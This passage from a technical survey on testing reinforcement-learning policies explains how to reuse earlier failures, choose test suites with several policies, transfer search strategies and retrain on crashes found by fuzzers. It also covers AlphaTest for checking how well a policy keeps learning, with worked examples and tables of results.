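If the policy has improved everywhere, the old results are still a good guide to where to test. A tester who runs 1,000 tests between two parked cars has a 98 percent chance of finding a failure, compared with 52 percent for 1,000 random tests. If the failures now occur elsewhere, the 1,000 tests between parked cars have a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, while random testing would find about 12 failures. The tester would correctly conclude that the policy had become 4,000 times safer between parked cars, but might not notice that it now fails in one of every 50 starts with no cars nearby.

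The tester doesn't know in advance which case applies, so splitting the budget is safer. With 500 guided and 500 random tests, the chance of finding a failure is 91 percent in the first case and over 99 percent in the second.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the configurations that had failed during training, starting with the most recent. For the median humanoid policy, this replay found a failure after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But for one of the five policies, none of the old failures recurred, though random testing showed that it still failed on other configurations. They suggest that a policy can learn to handle the cases it encountered in training and still fail in others.

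Replay did not help in driving either. The developers had trained those policies on unusually sharp bends, so fewer than 20 of the failed tracks could occur in the test distribution, and none of those caused another failure. On the humanoid, the predictor found failures far sooner than replay did, probably because it can give a high score to a new pose that resembles old failures.

### Test suites chosen with several policies

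How often policies fail the same tests depends on the task. Betten and colleagues measured this on four simple video games, using 20 evaluation policies per game that had no part in choosing the tests. Each test starts the policy in a particular game state, and the policy fails if the game ends within ten steps. About 88 percent of the evaluation policies also failed tests that one policy had failed in Space Invaders, compared with about 25 percent in Breakout.

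The difficulty of the situation therefore seems to matter most in Space Invaders, while many Breakout failures are specific to one policy. Even 25 percent is probably far above the failure rate from an ordinary state, since these policies play well and their games normally last much longer than ten steps.

To build a test suite that stays useful for new policies, Betten and colleagues run each candidate test with several policies. A test's difficulty score is the share of policies that fail it, so a test that four of five policies fail scores 0.8. If all of them fail, the test scores zero because it may be impossible.

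Choosing only the hardest tests could fill the suite with near-copies. The method therefore sorts tests into a grid by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are in their actions, and keeps only the hardest test in each cell. In Space Invaders, this gave 30.9 different observations per test, compared with 2.3 for the 2,500 hardest tests overall. In Breakout, the number fell from 14.4 to 12.2.

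The table shows how often the evaluation policies failed tests from the fuzzer MDPFuzz. The fuzzer searched for failures of a single policy, and the tests were then selected using either that policy or a group of 15 policies.

| Game | Selected with 1 policy | Selected with 15 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | about 47% |
| Breakout | 24% | about 41% |
| Seaquest | 50% | 61% |
| Space Invaders | 88% | about 94% |

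Adding policies to the group brings diminishing gains. With *m* policies, the highest possible difficulty is (*m* − 1)/*m*, because at least one policy has to pass. Going from two policies to three raises this limit from 50 to 67 percent, but going from 15 to 16 raises it by less than half a percentage point. The number of runs grows in proportion to *m*, since every policy has to run every candidate.

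All the policies for a game came from the same training algorithm and script, and they differed mainly because of randomness in training. The results are therefore better evidence that a suite will work for the next version of a policy than that it will work for a policy trained differently. A fixed suite will also reveal a weakness that is new to the latest policy only if one of its tests happens to trigger it.

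### Carrying over a search strategy

When a failure depends on a sequence of events, there may be no single failing configuration to reuse. Corso and Kochenderfer instead reuse what an earlier search learned. In their pedestrian example, a learner chooses the pedestrian's movement at each step using Q-values, which estimate future reward. The search on a new system can use Q-values learned on earlier systems.

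The combined estimate for a state *s* is

*Q*(*s*) = *w*₀(*s*) · *Q*₀(*s*) + *w*₁(*s*) · *Q*₁(*s*) + … + *w*ₖ(*s*) · *Q*ₖ(*s*),

where *Q*₁ to *Q*ₖ come from searches on earlier systems and *Q*₀ starts from scratch. A small network learns the weights, which add up to 1 and can differ from state to state.

Suppose an earlier car had a blind spot, and the old estimate for a pedestrian stepping into the road there is 0.8. The new, barely trained estimate is 0.1. If the old estimate has a weight of 0.75, the combined value is 0.625, so the search tries this movement early. If the new car detects the pedestrian and stops, training can shift the weight towards the new estimate.

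This works poorly when the new system fails in a similar way but in a different place, for example because its blind spot is on the other side. Corso and Kochenderfer therefore also tried a version that learns to transform the state before applying an old estimate, and to transform the estimate's output. If the state transformation mirrors the scene, what was learned about a blind spot on the left can be used for one on the right.

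Both versions were tested on four series of systems. In the grid tasks, a policy moves towards rewards while the search controls an opponent that tries to catch it. Unless noted otherwise, the last column compares the number of training steps with the number for a search from scratch.

| Task | How the systems differ | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, improving policy | ten versions saved during training | up to 50% fewer with the basic version |
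| Driving, improving car | blind spot shrinks from 30° to 6° in ten stages | over 90% fewer in some cases |
| Grid, comparable policies | different walls and rewards | more with the basic version, up to 50% fewer with transformations |
| Driving, comparable cars | nine blind spots with different directions and widths | fewer with transformations than with the basic version for many cars |

A simpler approach was to retrain only the last layer of the network from the previous search. This gave the new search a head start, but in three of the four tasks it never became as good as a search from scratch.

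The largest saving comes from the task that favours reuse most. In that task, the improving car's blind spot always points in the same direction and only gets narrower, so each new blind spot lies inside the previous one. The car follows fixed rules and does not learn, whereas retraining a real policy could create blind spots elsewhere. The comparable cars are a better test of failures that move, and the learned transformations were useful for them.

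The savings also leave out the work done in the earlier searches, which is reasonable if the developers needed those searches anyway. However, the combined network grows with every version unless someone compresses it.

### Retraining on the failures that a search found

Developers can also use the failures to repair the policy. Kang and colleagues tried this on the two-legged robot from their fuzzer comparison. For each fuzzer, they combined 10,000 steps from the crashes it had found with 90,000 ordinary steps from the original training. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be sampled as an ordinary one, so crash steps made up slightly more than half of the training samples.

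They then ran every fuzzer on every retrained policy for another 12 hours and compared the policies on 1,000 held-out random configurations, of which the original policy failed 16. The last column counts regressions, which are tests that the original policy passed and the retrained one failed.

| Source of the crashes | Crashes found by the same fuzzer | Crashes found by random testing | Failures in 1,000 set-aside tests | Of these, regressions |
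|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | no change | +48% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | 19 | 15 |

Retraining with QDFuzz made the policy safer in the situations that QDFuzz tends to find and less safe elsewhere. QDFuzz itself found 1,414 crashes in the retrained policy, down from 2,418 in the original, and by that measure alone its repair seems to be the best. But MDPFuzz found 31 percent more crashes after the retraining, and random testing found 15 percent more.

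Only the crashes from SeqDivFuzz produced a policy in which all six methods found fewer crashes. The reductions ranged from 2 to almost 80 percent, although SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its crashes. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report how much these results varied between repetitions, so part of the difference may be luck.

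The set-aside tests show how quickly a map of failures can go out of date. The original policy failed 16 of the 1,000 tests. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes fixed 12 of these failures but introduced 15 regressions, so the retrained policy failed 19 tests. The failure rate hardly changed, but for every source of crashes, between 69 and 88 percent of the failures after retraining were new.

These counts are too small to rank the repairs. The 12-hour random tests measure the overall failure rate better because they include hundreds of thousands of episodes. In those tests, three of the repairs lowered the failure rate and three raised it. The experiment also lacks a policy retrained for the same length of time on ordinary steps alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the crashes from that of further training. It covers only one task because repeating it in the city-driving simulator would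 have taken more than a month of training.

### Testing whether a policy can keep learning

Some policies are meant to keep learning after release, when their environment changes. *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) presents a way to test in advance how much change such a policy can handle. The tool, AlphaTest, changes the environment, continues training the policy, and checks whether it succeeds in the changed environment and can still do its original task.

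In Cart Pole, for example, AlphaTest can make the cart and the pole heavier. The original task counts as solved at an average reward of 475. The policy has adapted if it reaches 380 in the changed environment, and it has kept its old skill if it still reaches 450 in the original one. Because training involves chance, AlphaTest repeats it three times and takes the majority result.

The search looks for the border between changes that the policy can learn to handle and changes that it can't:

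1. Increase the parameters in large steps until the policy no longer adapts.
2. Take one environment where it adapts and one where it doesn't, and move one parameter to the midpoint between them.
3. Continue the training there. The result replaces whichever of the two environments had the same outcome.
4. Repeat until the two environments are close enough together, then look for another part of the border.

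In one worked example, the policy adapts with a cart mass of 1 and a pole mass of 0.1, but not with masses of 10 and 4. The tool tries a cart mass of 5.5 with a pole mass of 4, and only one of three training runs succeeds. It then reduces the pole mass to 2.05, and two of three succeed, so the border lies between these two environments.

AlphaTest fills in the rest of the map from neighbouring results. Using slightly fewer environments than random search, it found more pairs with one member on each side of the border in 11 of 12 combinations of task and training algorithm. The table shows results for two tasks in which the search varied two parameters. DQN and SAC, like PPO, are reinforcement learning algorithms.

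| Task | Algorithm | Environments where the policy adapts | Of these, old skill kept | Adapts and keeps old skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | PPO | 29% | 95% | 28% |
| Cart Pole | DQN | 27% | 76% | 21% |
| Cart Pole | SAC | 12% | 86% | 10% |
| Mountain Car | PPO | 1.0% | 55% | 0.6% |
| Mountain Car | DQN | 0.4% | 80% | 0.3% |
| Mountain Car | SAC | 0.2% | 82% | 0.2% |

In Mountain Car, PPO keeps its old skill in only 55 percent of the environments it adapts to, the lowest rate of the algorithms tested. But because it adapts to more environments than the others, it also has the largest share where it both adapts and keeps its old skill. The percentages depend on how far the tester lets the parameters vary, so they cannot be compared between the two tasks.

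A policy that passes this check may still have a new high-risk region, because the check uses average reward. A Cart Pole policy that scores the full 500 points in nine of ten episodes and drops the pole almost immediately in the tenth still averages about 450. A tester who cares about rare failures would need to search the retrained policy for them separately.

The method is also slow, because every point on the map requires more training. The policies in this study took less than four minutes to train, yet some searches took over a day. Each point takes three runs, and each run can last half as long as the original training. For a policy that takes eight hours to train, as the humanoid did, a single environment could therefore take up to 12 hours.

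### Why passing the old tests is not enough

Rerunning the tests that failed before a repair is a quick way to check whether a known failure has come back. If those tests were in the retraining data, however, the policy may have learned to handle them without becoming safer in nearby cases.

The old failures are also a biased sample of their region. Near configuration C, the old policy failed from 62 of 100 starts. The retrained policy could park from all 62 and still collide from a fifth of the starts in the same area, all of them starts where the old policy succeeded. Rerunning the 62 old failures would never reveal these collisions. Testing 14 new random starts from the same area would reveal at least one with a probability of about 96 percent, because the chance that all 14 pass is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 percent.

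New random starts also make it possible to estimate a limit on the failure rate across the whole region. If 300 of them all pass, the rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the 3/*N* rule from the section on mathematical results. Retesting 300 old failures doesn't give such a limit, even if they all pass. Even a safe result for this region doesn't show whether slot 4 is safe, so some of the new tests have to come from the whole configuration space.

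Once developers train on these new tests, the tests are no longer an independent check, so each round of retraining needs fresh ones. If testers record the policy version with every result, they can still use older results to train a surrogate, as Uesato and colleagues did, without treating them as results for the current policy.
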